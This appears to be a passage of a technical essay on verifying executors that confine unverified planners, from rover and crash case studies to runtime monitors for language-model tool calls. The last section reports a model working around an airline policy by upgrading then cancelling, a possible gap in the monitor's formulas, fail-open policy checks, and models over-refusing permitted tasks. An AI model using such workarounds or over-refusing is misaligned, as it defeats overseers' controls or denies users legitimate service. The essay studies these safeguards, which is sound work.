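GenoM's two zeros were expected, since it had no mechanism for those rules, but the first BIP version was supposed to ensure that required activities came first. It got a zero because somebody had accidentally left the connector for this rule out of the BIP model. The running program matched the model, so it had the same error. A search for deadlocks does not reveal a missing rule, because a system without the rule can still run without getting stuck.

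The single hang in the second BIP version had a different cause. Powell and colleagues traced it to a defect in the code generator, the program that turned the proved BIP model into software for the robot. The model was sound, but the defect made the robot's software differ slightly from it.

The testers' rules were at fault in GenoM's five needless enforcements. They had taken the rules from GenoM's documentation, which did not mention that an initialisation request interrupts every running activity, so the analysis counted these interruptions as errors. Correcting the rule would clear only two of the five missions, because the other three also contained missed enforcements. It would also lower the scores of both BIP versions, whose programmers had followed the documentation and left the feature out. Nobody had an authoritative specification that could settle which behaviour was right.

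In the remaining 11 missions, the second BIP version appeared to let a forbidden request through. Powell and colleagues read these recordings by hand and concluded that the executor had acted correctly every time. They had recorded the messages outside the modules, where the kind of delay that caused R2C's errors can put two nearly simultaneous events in the wrong order. For example, if a GoTo request on its way to the module was recorded just before SetSpeed's success report, GoTo would seem to have come too early, even though SetSpeed had finished by the time the module received the request.

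If this explanation is right for all 11, the second BIP version handled 292 of the 293 missions correctly, or 99.7%. The explanation is plausible, but the team examined only recordings with bad results, so the check could only improve the executor's score. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that a delay can also make a real failure look correct, and that nobody would notice because the recording would look normal. They suggest flagging every result that depends on two events very close together, and having modules send an extra reply when they start to process a request.

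All 293 missions were random variations on one original. A planner that searches for gaps would try the dangerous moments on purpose. Powell and colleagues suggest generating tests that target the conditions in each rule.

### Checking the parts left out

The executive on Deep Space 1 failed in code that nobody had checked formally. Bernard and colleagues recommend formal methods for the whole software engine. This is expensive, but many missions can share the cost because the engine stays the same from one mission to the next.

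Writing a formal model now takes less work than when the Ames group spent 12 person-weeks on one. *Specula* (2026) describes an AI system that writes formal models of existing software and uses a model checker to search them. It found 249 bugs across 48 systems, 207 of them new. Its developers reported 89, and the maintainers of those systems have so far confirmed 68. However, over 99% of the properties it generated were safety properties, so it rarely checks liveness properties such as the Ames group's rule that tasks must eventually end after a condition fails.

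Some code always stays outside the proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build verified checkers for the answers of untrusted solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical problems. The guarantee still relies on compilers, on the core of the proof software, and on parsers that no human has read. The paper warns in particular about the last step, where a checker reports its result, because printing the wrong verdict makes the proof of everything before it useless. A robot's executor has a similar weak point in the code that passes an accepted request to the motors.

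### Changes made after the proof

The faulty code on Deep Space 1 was written after the 1997 check, so even a check of the entire executive that year would have missed it. One remedy is to repeat the proof after every change. This works when the proof takes minutes, but people will put it off when it takes more than 112 hours, as it did for the drone mission that Ingrand checked at LAAS.

A team can also make fewer changes to tested code. From January 1999, a board of senior team members reviewed every proposed correction to the Remote Agent. It rejected 18 of 66, including 6 of the last 10, because each correction altered software that had already passed several rounds of tests, and there was no time to repeat them all. The team often restricted the mission to avoid a known bug instead of fixing it. It decided to fly on Friday without the repair for the same reason. This approach was sensible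 for a six-hour experiment under constant supervision, but an executor meant to confine any planner cannot rely on the planner to avoid a known bug.

When a proof fails, engineers can correct the program or weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that weakening a rule under pressure to release is hard to detect because it looks like engineering judgement, and recommends reviewing such changes as strictly as code. Dala's designers had good reasons to weaken a rule when they allowed the navigation module to read an old map as long as it stopped the drive.

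### Keeping the model and the program together

A model can differ from the code when the translation is done by hand or by a faulty program. The Ames group had to translate Lisp into Java by hand for its weekend search. It also replaced an unlimited counter with one that returned to zero after every third signal, because SPIN could not have explored numbers that grew without limit. In the model, three new signals would therefore look the same as none. The group had not proved that this simplification was harmless, and later built a tool that derived a safe one automatically.

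One remedy is to run the checked model itself. LAAS did this on Dala and has continued since. *GenoM3 Templates* (2018) describes how the next version of GenoM generates models for two verification tools from the same component description, and how one of those models can replace the ordinary component on the robot. Ingrand notes, however, that a more recent tool translates behaviour trees into BIP and checks the resulting model but does not run it.

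In the system that Ingrand uses for robot skills, the version of a model used for checking allows every sequence of steps that the running version can take, so any safety property proved for the checked version also holds for the running one. But this guarantee applies only to the models. The engine that runs the model can have bugs, as Dala's code generator did, and the proof does not cover the C and C++ functions that the engine calls. Ingrand also recommends watching the running model to see whether it does what its designers intended, and calls this necessary but not sufficient.

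Engineers can instead keep a separate program and compare it with the model on many inputs. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) did this for software that governs what AI programs may do. The team proved a specification correct and then ran it alongside the real program. The comparison exposed a defect that ordinary tests had missed, at the boundary between two subsystems, within the first 188 random inputs. The final comparison tested seven properties on at least 10,000 inputs each and found no disagreements.

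For each property, that puts the rate of disagreement below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence, on inputs drawn in the same way. A planner does not choose its requests that way, and one that looks for weaknesses may send a rare input that causes a disagreement. The paper compares its evidence with that for seL4, an operating-system kernel. This comparison is too generous, because the seL4 team proved that its C code matches the specification.

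Proving properties of the source code itself removes the need for a separate model. Havelund and colleagues argued for this after the flight, because code contains details that a design leaves out, and any of them can cause a failure. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports such proofs for a widely used collection of code in the programming language Rust. For each function covered, a machine-checked proof shows that certain dangerous operations, such as misuse of memory, cannot occur. The proofs don't cover other kinds of error, and the compiler still has to translate the code correctly.

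### Checking the rules themselves

None of these remedies would have restored Dala's missing connector or corrected GenoM's manual, but writing rules formally can expose some mistakes of this kind. The Rust effort found missing safety warnings and documentation that misdescribed what functions do, though it found no new memory errors that an attacker could exploit. A similar formal description of GenoM might have revealed the hidden effect of initialisation requests, if its author had looked at the code as well as the manual.

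Powell and colleagues also found it useful to compare several executors, because a difference between them pointed to an error in one of them or in the testers' rules. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* used two checkers for each file format for the same reason, and independent reviewers found defects in both its specifications and published standards. But two teams working from the same faulty manual can make the same mistake, as the programmers of both BIP versions did when they left out GenoM's undocumented feature.

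No proof can establish that a specification contains every rule it should. *After Cheap Discovery* gives the example of a designer who trusts the wrong component. If the specification contains the same mistake, a proof will still confirm that the program meets the specification.

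## Assumptions about the world that the planner can break

A proof about an executor holds only in surroundings that meet the proof's assumptions, however good the rules and the code are. The planner decides where the robot goes, so it can take the robot into surroundings the proof doesn't cover without sending any request that the executor has a reason to refuse.

### A stopping rule on sand

An executor that stops a robot before a ledge also has to allow for the delay before the brakes act. It therefore starts to brake before the distance to the ledge falls below

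v²/2b + vτ

As before, v is the speed, b is the braking deceleration and τ is the longest delay. With v = 2 m/s, b = 2 m/s² and τ = 0.1 s, the rule requires 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 metres.

Engineers can prove that this executor keeps the robot from going over the ledge for every planner, provided that b is at least 2. Suppose they measured b on firm ground, and the planner then takes a shortcut across sand that halves b. The robot needs 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 metres to stop, but the executor still starts to brake at 1.2 metres, so the robot goes over the ledge at about 1.4 m/s.

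The executor has followed its rule exactly, and the theorem is still true, because it applies only when b is at least 2. That condition is a leaking assumption, one that the proof of one layer relies on and that another layer, or the world, can make false. Here the planner made it false by choosing the route.

The formula also assumes that speed stays constant during the delay. If the last accepted request was to accelerate at 1 m/s², the robot reaches 2.1 m/s before the brakes act and needs about 1.31 metres to stop. The executor can allow for this by using the longer distance or by limiting acceleration near the ledge. It cannot allow for the sand in the same way unless it has some information about the ground.

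### Six assumptions behind one rule

The stopping rule relies on several kinds of assumption, and a planner can break each of them with requests that look reasonable.

| The proof assumes | The planner can break it by | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| true sensor state | choosing a route through dust or glare | if the distance reads 0.3 m too long, braking starts 0.9 m from the ledge |
| timing | sending a burst of requests that delays the stop | with a delay of 0.3 s, the robot needs 1.6 m |
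| physical model | driving onto sand | the robot needs 2.2 m |
| meaning and units of parameters | setting b in feet, as 6.6 instead of 2 | braking starts 0.5 m from the ledge |
| an active safety layer | switching to a mode without the check | the robot does not brake |
| a safe fallback | driving to a place where stopping is dangerous | the robot stops correctly and something hits it |

Most of these assumptions can fail without the planner causing it, for example when rain wets the ground. The planner matters because it can make a rare condition common. If 1% of the terrain is sand, a planner that picks the shortest route may still send the robot across sand on every trip.

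Investigators have published detailed accounts of three accidents in which assumptions of these kinds were false. The accidents are evidence of how competent teams come to rely on a false condition that a proof would also have assumed. They are not examples of a proof failing, because none of the executors had been formally verified.

### Units that the contract specified and nobody checked

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, in December 1998 and lost it on arrival in September 1999. During the journey, the spacecraft occasionally fired small thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation. Each firing also changed its course slightly. Software on the ground calculated the push from each firing and passed it to the navigators in a file.

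According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required newton-seconds, but the ground software wrote pound-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds. For a thruster firing of 44.5 newton-seconds, the file contained the number 10, which the navigation software read as 10 newton-seconds. A check for plausible values would probably have accepted it.

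The interface contract was therefore correct, but the program did not follow it. A NASA safety message (2009) attributes the loss to a verification process that never confirmed that the software met its requirements. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had tested the software from end to end.

In this mission, people and software on the ground planned, and the spacecraft carried out their commands. The on-board software calculated the same pushes in the correct units, and all systems worked normally until the signal disappeared behind Mars. A valid proof of the on-board software would not necessarily have saved the spacecraft, which followed its commands to an altitude of about 57 kilometres instead of the planned 226.

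A decision elsewhere in the project made the error much worse. The orbiter's solar array was asymmetrical, so sunlight kept turning the spacecraft, and the thrusters had to fire 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft daily to cancel this effect, but they later dropped the flip as unnecessary and did not tell the navigators.

### A safety layer that the planner switched off

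In March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had a factory system that could brake by itself for pedestrians. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that this system worked when a person drove but switched off automatically when Uber's software took over. Turning on the unverified planner therefore disabled a layer that might have caught its mistakes.

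The companies had technical reasons for this. Both systems used radar on the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed perfect sensors, but the simulated impact speeds are far below the actual 39 mph.

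Uber's software had its own emergency function, which relied on several further assumptions. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept changing its classification of her among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

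With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency. It then held back the brakes for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms and expected the human operator to take over. It did not alert her during that second. Afterward, it would brake hard only if a deceleration of 7 m/s² could still prevent the collision. Braking at that rate was no longer enough, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

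This design was harmful because its stopping rule permitted hard braking only when that would avoid a collision, and so treated a slow impact and a fast one as the same outcome. At the start of the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and needed about 27 metres to stop at the braking limit of 7 m/s². Based on the recorded speeds, the woman was about 22 metres away, so the car could not avoid hitting her within that limit. Braking at the limit straight away would still have reduced the impact speed to less than 20 mph if the brakes had reached full force at once, but a separate limit on how quickly braking could build up prevented this.

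The last fallback was the operator, who was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of this risk as a contributing one. Alves and colleagues write that current safety assurance in aviation also depends on handing control from an automated function to a human. But the planner can break the assumption that the operator is attentive, since a planner that drives well for hours gives the operator little reason to keep watching.

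Uber removed the conflict between the two systems before it resumed testing in December 2018. It changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority, so Volvo's system could stay on. It also removed the one-second delay and let its software brake hard to soften a collision.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped on top of her. It then drove on for about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her underneath.

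The second movement was a fallback. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software either pulled over or stayed still after a collision, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. An analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, published by Cruise (2024), traces the choice to a wrong estimate of the pedestrian's position. The software classified the collision as a side impact, which called for a stop in the outermost lane. A frontal collision with a person would have called for an emergency stop.

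The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this wrong choice should not have moved it. But the map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software concluded that it still had to pull over. Together, the false facts about the collision and the road caused a safety measure to produce a second accident. Exponent found no hardware or software component that failed to work as designed.

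Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, criticises the goal of the manoeuvre, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". The industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk is not minimal. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that after any collision the car wait briefly for remote help, and not move until the system has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the car.

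Staying still is not always right either. A car that stops on a railway crossing has to move. Cruise had received heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design. Pulling over is safe only if the software has the correct positions of the lane, other traffic and anyone the car has hit. Staying still after a low-speed collision in a city street depends on fewer facts, so it is the better default when the facts are in doubt.

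A fallback also has to be ready. The Mars Climate Orbiter team had a fifth course correction available for emergencies. About an hour before arrival, new data put the closest approach as low as 110 kilometres, and the team discussed using the correction to raise the orbit. But nobody had completed the analysis, tests and procedures for it, and the spacecraft's automatic arrival sequence left no time to send the commands and check the result.

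Testing alone was unlikely to expose the fault in Cruise's fallback. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. A model checker could have found the fault without any driving, but only if somebody had written a model in which a person could be under the car.

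### Comparing the world with the model

One remedy is to check during operation whether the proof's assumptions about the world still hold. ModelPlex, a method developed by Mitsch and Platzer, generates these checks, called monitors, from the model used in the proof. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares them with the monitors of the Simplex architecture, since both can safeguard the decisions of an unverified controller. ModelPlex monitors also come with a proof of correctness and check the system's physical behaviour as well as its commands.

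The starting point is a proved statement of the form

A → [α*] S

Here α is one cycle of the model, including both the controller's decision and the motion that follows. The statement means that if A holds at the start, the safety condition S holds after any number of cycles. For each cycle of the real robot, the monitor then has to answer one question: could the model have gone from the previous measured state to the current one? Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, write this as

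⟨α⟩ (x⁺ = x)

which means that some run of α ends with the values x⁺ that the robot has just measured. ModelPlex turns this formula into ordinary arithmetic conditions before the robot starts, so the robot only has to evaluate them. The central theorem about the method guarantees that the resulting checks preserve the safety proved for the model.

In the ledge example, the model requires the speed to fall by at least 0.2 m/s during each tenth of a second of braking. On sand, the speed falls only from 2.0 to 1.9 m/s in that time. No run of the model includes such a small drop, so the monitor raises an alarm in the first cycle.

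This alarm comes too late if the robot began to brake at the last permitted moment. By then, it is about 0.8 metres from the ledge and needs 1.8 metres to stop on sand. The monitor has correctly detected that the proof no longer applies, but the only fallback is braking, which depends on the same false value of b. The robot would have to detect the sand earlier, for instance by briefly testing its brakes whenever it reaches new ground.

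Measurement errors delay the alarm further. If each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s, a fall from 2.0 to 1.9 is consistent with the model, because the true speeds might have been 2.0 and 1.8. The readings contradict the model only after 0.3 seconds, when the robot has travelled more than half of its remaining metre. Mitsch and Platzer extended ModelPlex to systems whose sensors only partly reveal the true state, so that a monitor can account for such errors. The check remains valid, but it is still limited to the information the sensors provide.

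The Cruise car had a simple check of this general kind, although nobody had derived it from a proof. The trapped pedestrian made the car's left rear wheel turn out of step with the others, and about four seconds after the car had started to pull over, the accumulated difference triggered a stop. Without the check, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. The check detected only a mismatch between expected and actual motion, not a person. A strength of such monitors is that designers do not have to foresee the cause of a mismatch, but in this case the mismatch appeared only after the fallback had begun to cause harm.

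### Larger margins and second measurements

Engineers can also prove the stopping rule for worse ground than they expect. If they assume that b is only 1 m/s², the robot brakes 2.2 metres before the ledge and is safe on both firm ground and this sand. But it also stays farther from every ledge, even where its brakes work well. If the task requires it to come within 1.2 metres of a ledge before braking, it has to slow to about 1.45 m/s.

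A margin protects only against errors smaller than itself. On ice with b = 0.5 m/s², the robot would need 4.2 metres to stop. The Mars Climate Orbiter could survive an altitude as low as 80 kilometres, and its planned altitude was 146 kilometres above that, but the error came to about 169 kilometres. The margin was meant for ordinary navigation errors, and a wrong unit produces errors of a different size. No margin in the braking distance would have corrected Cruise's choice of fallback.

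A second, independent measurement can expose an error that exceeds any reasonable margin. The Mars Climate Orbiter regularly transmitted its own figures for the velocity changes, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. NASA says that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have revealed the wrong unit. The tracking data alone were a poor check because they measured movement along the line between the spacecraft and the Earth, and most of the thrust acted at right angles to it.

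Measurements must also fail in different ways, and the software needs a rule for handling disagreements between them. The navigators had several estimates of the orbiter's course, and those based only on Doppler data consistently put it closer to Mars. They never resolved the difference. On the Cruise car, the bodywork hid much of the pedestrian from the laser scanners, but a side camera showed her legs throughout. The software detected her legs briefly, then failed to classify or track them. A rule against moving while an unexplained object is next to the car would have made better use of the camera.

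*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 61 defences for robots controlled by large learned models. It reports that most work at the level of actions and their execution, and that the integrity of the robot's record of the world has received comparatively little attention.

### Keeping the robot where the assumptions hold

The most direct remedy for the sand is to keep the robot off it. Engineers survey the area, mark the firm ground on a map, and make the executor reject any route that leaves it. "The ground is firm" then moves from the contract's assumptions to its guarantees, and the claim again holds for every planner. The edge of the firm area becomes a boundary like the ledge, so the robot has to start braking 1.2 metres before it.

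The executor has to enforce this limit itself. If the planner were only instructed to avoid sand, the assumption would still depend on the planner obeying. Samani and Atkeson make the same point about language models, noting that a system can restrict a model's options only if it can enforce the restriction independently of the model.

The rule replaces an assumption about the ground with assumptions about the map and the robot's position. These are often easier to check, but they can be false. If the position estimate can be wrong by half a metre, the robot has to brake 1.7 metres before the boundary. Wind can blow sand onto ground that was firm during the survey. A wrong lane edge in this kind of map contributed to the Cruise crash.

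Restricting where a system operates can also fail to ensure that its assumptions hold. Uber's software would take control only on routes that the company had mapped in detail, although operators had to judge conditions such as bad weather. The Tempe crash happened on one of these routes, which the fleet had driven about 50,000 times. The map was accurate enough, but the software's assumption about where people cross the road was false there. Operators told the investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing in places that didn't fit this assumption.

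Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a maximum speed of 25 mph instead of 45. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the lower limit cut the distance needed to stop from about 29 metres to 9, assuming deceleration of 7 m/s². A lower speed limit also helps with hazards missing from the model, because it leaves more time to detect them and makes a collision less severe.

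## Language models calling software tools under contract

A language model that uses software tools fits the same design as a robot with an unproved planner, with the model as the planner. Its requests are tool calls, short structured messages that name a tool and give its arguments, such as "cancel reservation RES123". An ordinary program reads each message, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. That program and the tools form the executor, and the confinement claim applies here unchanged.

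Software is easier to confine than a rover in that the executor nearly always has a safe response. If an airline's executor refuses a call, the database stays as it was, whereas a rover close to a ledge may have no safe action. But a refusal can leave a job half done, for example if the model has already cancelled a flight and the executor then refuses the refund.

### Three meanings of "verified tool"

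Developers call a tool "verified" after doing any of three different things. Suppose a refund tool's contract has a precondition that the amount is at most $500 and a postcondition that the tool pays exactly that amount.

| What the developers did | What they gained | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| wrote the contract down | the model and other programmers can read the limit | the model requests $900 and the tool pays it |
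| check the contract at every call | a request for $900 never reaches the tool | the model requests $400 and a bug makes the tool pay $4,000 |
| proved that the tool's code meets the contract | a request for $400 pays $400 | without a check at every call, the model requests $900, which the proof does not cover |

A full guarantee needs both the check and the proof. Most of the systems described here check calls and assume that the tools work.

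*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) comes closest to proving something about the tools themselves. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts for a model to use. An analysis program reads each script without running it and works out a set of effects, such as reading files or using the network, that includes everything the script could do. If the analysis is sound and the package declares every effect in that set, the script cannot exceed its declared effects on any input. This does not show that the script does its job, because a refund script that pays the wrong amount can have the same kinds of effect as a correct one.

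### A cancellation plan that skips a check

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a check at every tool call with a proof about the model's plan. In its main example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel reservation RES123. Two of the airline's rules apply here. The agent must first confirm that the customer has not flown any part of the trip, and the booking must be less than a day old.

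Before any customer arrives, a language model reads the policy and the descriptions of the tools. It drafts a precondition and postcondition for each tool, and a formula for each rule about the order of calls. The rule about flown flights becomes

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

A call to the cancellation tool may occur only after a call to the flown-status tool has returned "true" for the same reservation.

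For each task, the model then writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan is a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of the work and whose arrows make at most one tool call each. A guard is a condition that has to be true before the system can follow an arrow. The model's first plan for RES123 looks reasonable:

| Stage | Tool call | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | fetch the reservation | CHECK_AGE |
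| CHECK_AGE | compute the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | none | DO_CANCEL if the hours are at most 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | cancel the reservation | DONE |

SOTERIA translates the plan into statements for Dafny, a program that proves properties of code automatically, and Dafny checks three things:

- Every tool call meets the tool's precondition, given what the plan has established by then.
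- The plan can't get stuck. Here the guards "at most 24" and "more than 24" cover every case, so CHECK_RULES always has a way out.
- Every path to an end stage obeys every policy formula.

To check the policy, the translation adds a call log for each tool, which exists only in the proof. On the path through DO_CANCEL, the cancellation log has one entry and the flown-status log is empty. The formula requires an entry in the flown-status log, so Dafny rejects the plan before any tool runs. The error message identifies the formula, and the model can revise the plan up to eight times. A corrected plan checks the flown status after the lookup and cancels only if the result is "true".

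The proof covers every result the tools might return, as long as the tools meet their contracts. This is feasible partly because SOTERIA accepts only plans without loops. With ready-made, verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds, 65 of 68 plans passed within the eight retries, compared with 38 of 60 without them. If no version passes, SOTERIA goes ahead with the best partly verified plan.

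### Recovery after a block

In its usual mode, SOTERIA shows the model the remaining steps of its verified plan as guidance, but the model may call any tool. The guarantee therefore depends on a run-time monitor, which tests every call against the same contracts and formulas.

Suppose the model tries to cancel straight after the lookup. The monitor adds the proposed call to its record of completed calls and blocks it because the extended record breaks the formula. It also returns an instruction to check the flown status first. The model does so, gets "true" and repeats the cancellation, which the monitor now allows. A stricter mode permits only the calls that come next in the plan, but it would also block harmless ones, such as looking up a second reservation the customer mentioned.

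After each call, the monitor also checks the result against the tool's postcondition. The tool has already acted by this point, but the monitor ends the run if the result violates the postcondition, because the proof about the plan relied on it.

The formula requires the flown-status check to come first but not to be recent, so in a long session, a check made before take-off would still count after the aircraft had left. R2C, the filter on the Dala rover, had the same weakness because its record could be out of date. The weakness matters less in a short conversation with a customer, when the flown status has little time to change.

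### Full conformance on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark that involve files, documents and terminals. They used four models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They compared SOTERIA with four baselines: no guardrail, a second model that judged each call, and two rule-based monitors. With SOTERIA, none of the models broke a rule in any task. The best baseline result was 93% of tasks without a violation, which occurred in two cases. In one of them, the model completed only 2.3% of the tasks, so it had few chances to break a rule.

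A task counted as a success only if the model completed it without a violation. For each combination of model and benchmark, SOTERIA raised the success rate by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best baseline. On average, its success rate was 1.7 times as high. The table gives the results for Opus.

| Tasks | Completed without a guardrail, violations allowed | Success, best baseline | Success with SOTERIA |
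|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

He and colleagues counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a monitor that works correctly could hardly score less than 100%. The perfect conformance therefore confirms that the monitor works, but not that the formulas match the policies.

The monitor also produced most of the gain in conformance, with Dafny adding little. On the airline tasks, verifying the plans raised GPT-5.4-mini's conformance from 74% to 80% and Gemini's from 54% to 56%. Sub-plans added little, and the monitor brought both models to 100%. The monitor also produced the largest increase in success, from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini, presumably because a blocked model could make the missing check and then finish. He and colleagues did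 not test the monitor without a plan, so these results don't show how much the plan helps a blocked model recover.

The plan seems to have mattered most in retail. Without one, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected database change in 57% of the tasks that required one, and in all of them with SOTERIA.

SOTERIA did not clearly outperform AgentSpec, one of the rule-based monitors, when He and colleagues repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries. SOTERIA averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Enforcing the rules with SOTERIA also reduced the number of Toolathlon tasks that Opus completed.

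### Contracts drafted by models and corrected by people

SOTERIA still needed manual work. People inspected the contracts and formulas that the model had drafted and wrote any that were missing. They also went through each policy clause by clause to make sure that every rule about changing data had at least one formula, if the rule could be checked from the record of calls. This work took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 formulas in total. When He and colleagues audited their results, they still found wrong and missing formulas, which they corrected.

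One of their examples suggests that the formulas may still leave a gap. The airline lets customers cancel business-class tickets. In a run without a guardrail, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, which He and colleagues describe as a workaround the policy does not permit. But the cancellation formula accepts any earlier lookup that returned "business", and the modification formulas allow a change of cabin. A model that upgraded the ticket, looked it up again, confirmed the flown status and then cancelled would apparently satisfy all of them.

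In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) tested how well models can draft contracts without this help. They gave models the documentation of 100 invented tools, records of successful runs, or both. Each contract lists what a tool needs and produces, and a filter uses the contracts to show an agent only the tool that is useful next. When Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the contracts from the documentation alone, the filter offered the right tool at 84.1% of steps. When Opus also had the records, the figure rose to 100%. For instance, the documentation of a calendar search mentioned a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one event, and only the records showed that the search supplied it.

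Agents completed 98% of their tasks with these learned contracts, 99% with handwritten contracts, and 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools. However, the tools only simulated their effects, and the filter hides tools but does not check calls. Records of successful runs also contain no calls that an executor should refuse. For example, a thousand refunds below $500 would not show whether $500 is the limit. Learned contracts can therefore help a model find the right tool, but people still have to specify which calls to prohibit. Babu and Iyer also recommend human review for high-risk actions such as sending or deleting.

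### Checking a call before it runs, or its result afterwards

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a table of trusted facts that changes only when a tool's result passes its postcondition. In one example, a weather service leaves out the humidity, so ToolGate discards the answer and tries another service. With GPT-5.2, the full system completed an average of 57% of tasks in three realistic groups, compared with 52.5% without preconditions and 46.2% without postconditions.

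This way of checking results suits tools that only look things up. If a refund tool paid the customer but returned an incomplete receipt, ToolGate would discard the receipt, but the customer would still have the money. The next tool on its list might then pay the customer again.

ToolGate's published algorithm also tests preconditions before the model fills in the arguments. Such a test can check that a reservation exists, but it cannot limit the amount of a refund. The paper nevertheless counts invented identifiers among the errors that preconditions caught, so the program used in the experiments may have differed from the published algorithm.

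ContrAgent checks a tool call and its arguments before the tool runs. It turns each assume-guarantee contract into a small state machine that follows the sequence of calls. If a contract requires approval before a refund and limits refunds to $42, the state machine rejects a $50 refund even after approval. Xiao and colleagues designed ContrAgent's detailed refusals to help a model recover.

Xiao and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on tasks from seven areas of customer service, some of which the written procedures forbid.

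| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| model without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| procedure included in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Written instructions made the model so cautious that it refused many permitted tasks. Their effectiveness also depended on the model's ability. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, instructions blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. A confining executor should remain effective when the model is weaker.

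Some "eventually" rules are also easier to check in software because sessions end. One Toolathlon rule, for example, requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. No single call breaks this rule, so a violation is certain only when the session ends. Both SOTERIA and ContrAgent check such obligations at that point, and ContrAgent reminds the model of any it has not met. Neither can undo the write if the model stops without reading the file.

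### Contracts in 40 existing agents

Few agents in use have contracts this thorough. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agents where a program calls a language model and acts on its reply. One model worked out what each place should check from a description of its purpose, without seeing the code, while another extracted the checks the code contained. Human reviewers corrected both sets of checks.

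The code checked something both before and after the call in 82% of the places, but only 5.3% of the places met the whole expected contract. Typically, a program checks a reply's format but not whether its content is acceptable. It might check that the model has named a tool without checking that the tool was one it had been offered. In all five test runs of one assistant, the model chose a tool it had not been offered and the program accepted it, although nobody had tried to mislead the model. In a program with this fault, a filter that hides tools, like the one in Contract2Tool, cannot guarantee that the hidden tools won't be used.

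Most of the gaps were less serious than they seem from these numbers, since only 7% were missing checks that would have stopped or narrowed a route to a harmful effect. The expected contracts are also a reconstruction, and other analysts might have required somewhat less.

Weng and colleagues also found checks that approve a call when the check itself fails. One coding agent has an optional policy check that asks a model to answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the reply is empty or unreadable, the program allows the call. Five of the six paths through this code end in approval. A confining executor has to treat an unreadable verdict as a refusal.

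### Cedar and Amazon's gateway

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells an executor that refuses requests by default. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes a gateway that intercepts traffic between an agent and its tools and evaluates each request before allowing or denying it. According to AWS, once a customer attaches a set of policies, the gateway blocks everything that no policy permits. The check runs outside the agent's code, so the agent's programmers can't weaken it by accident.

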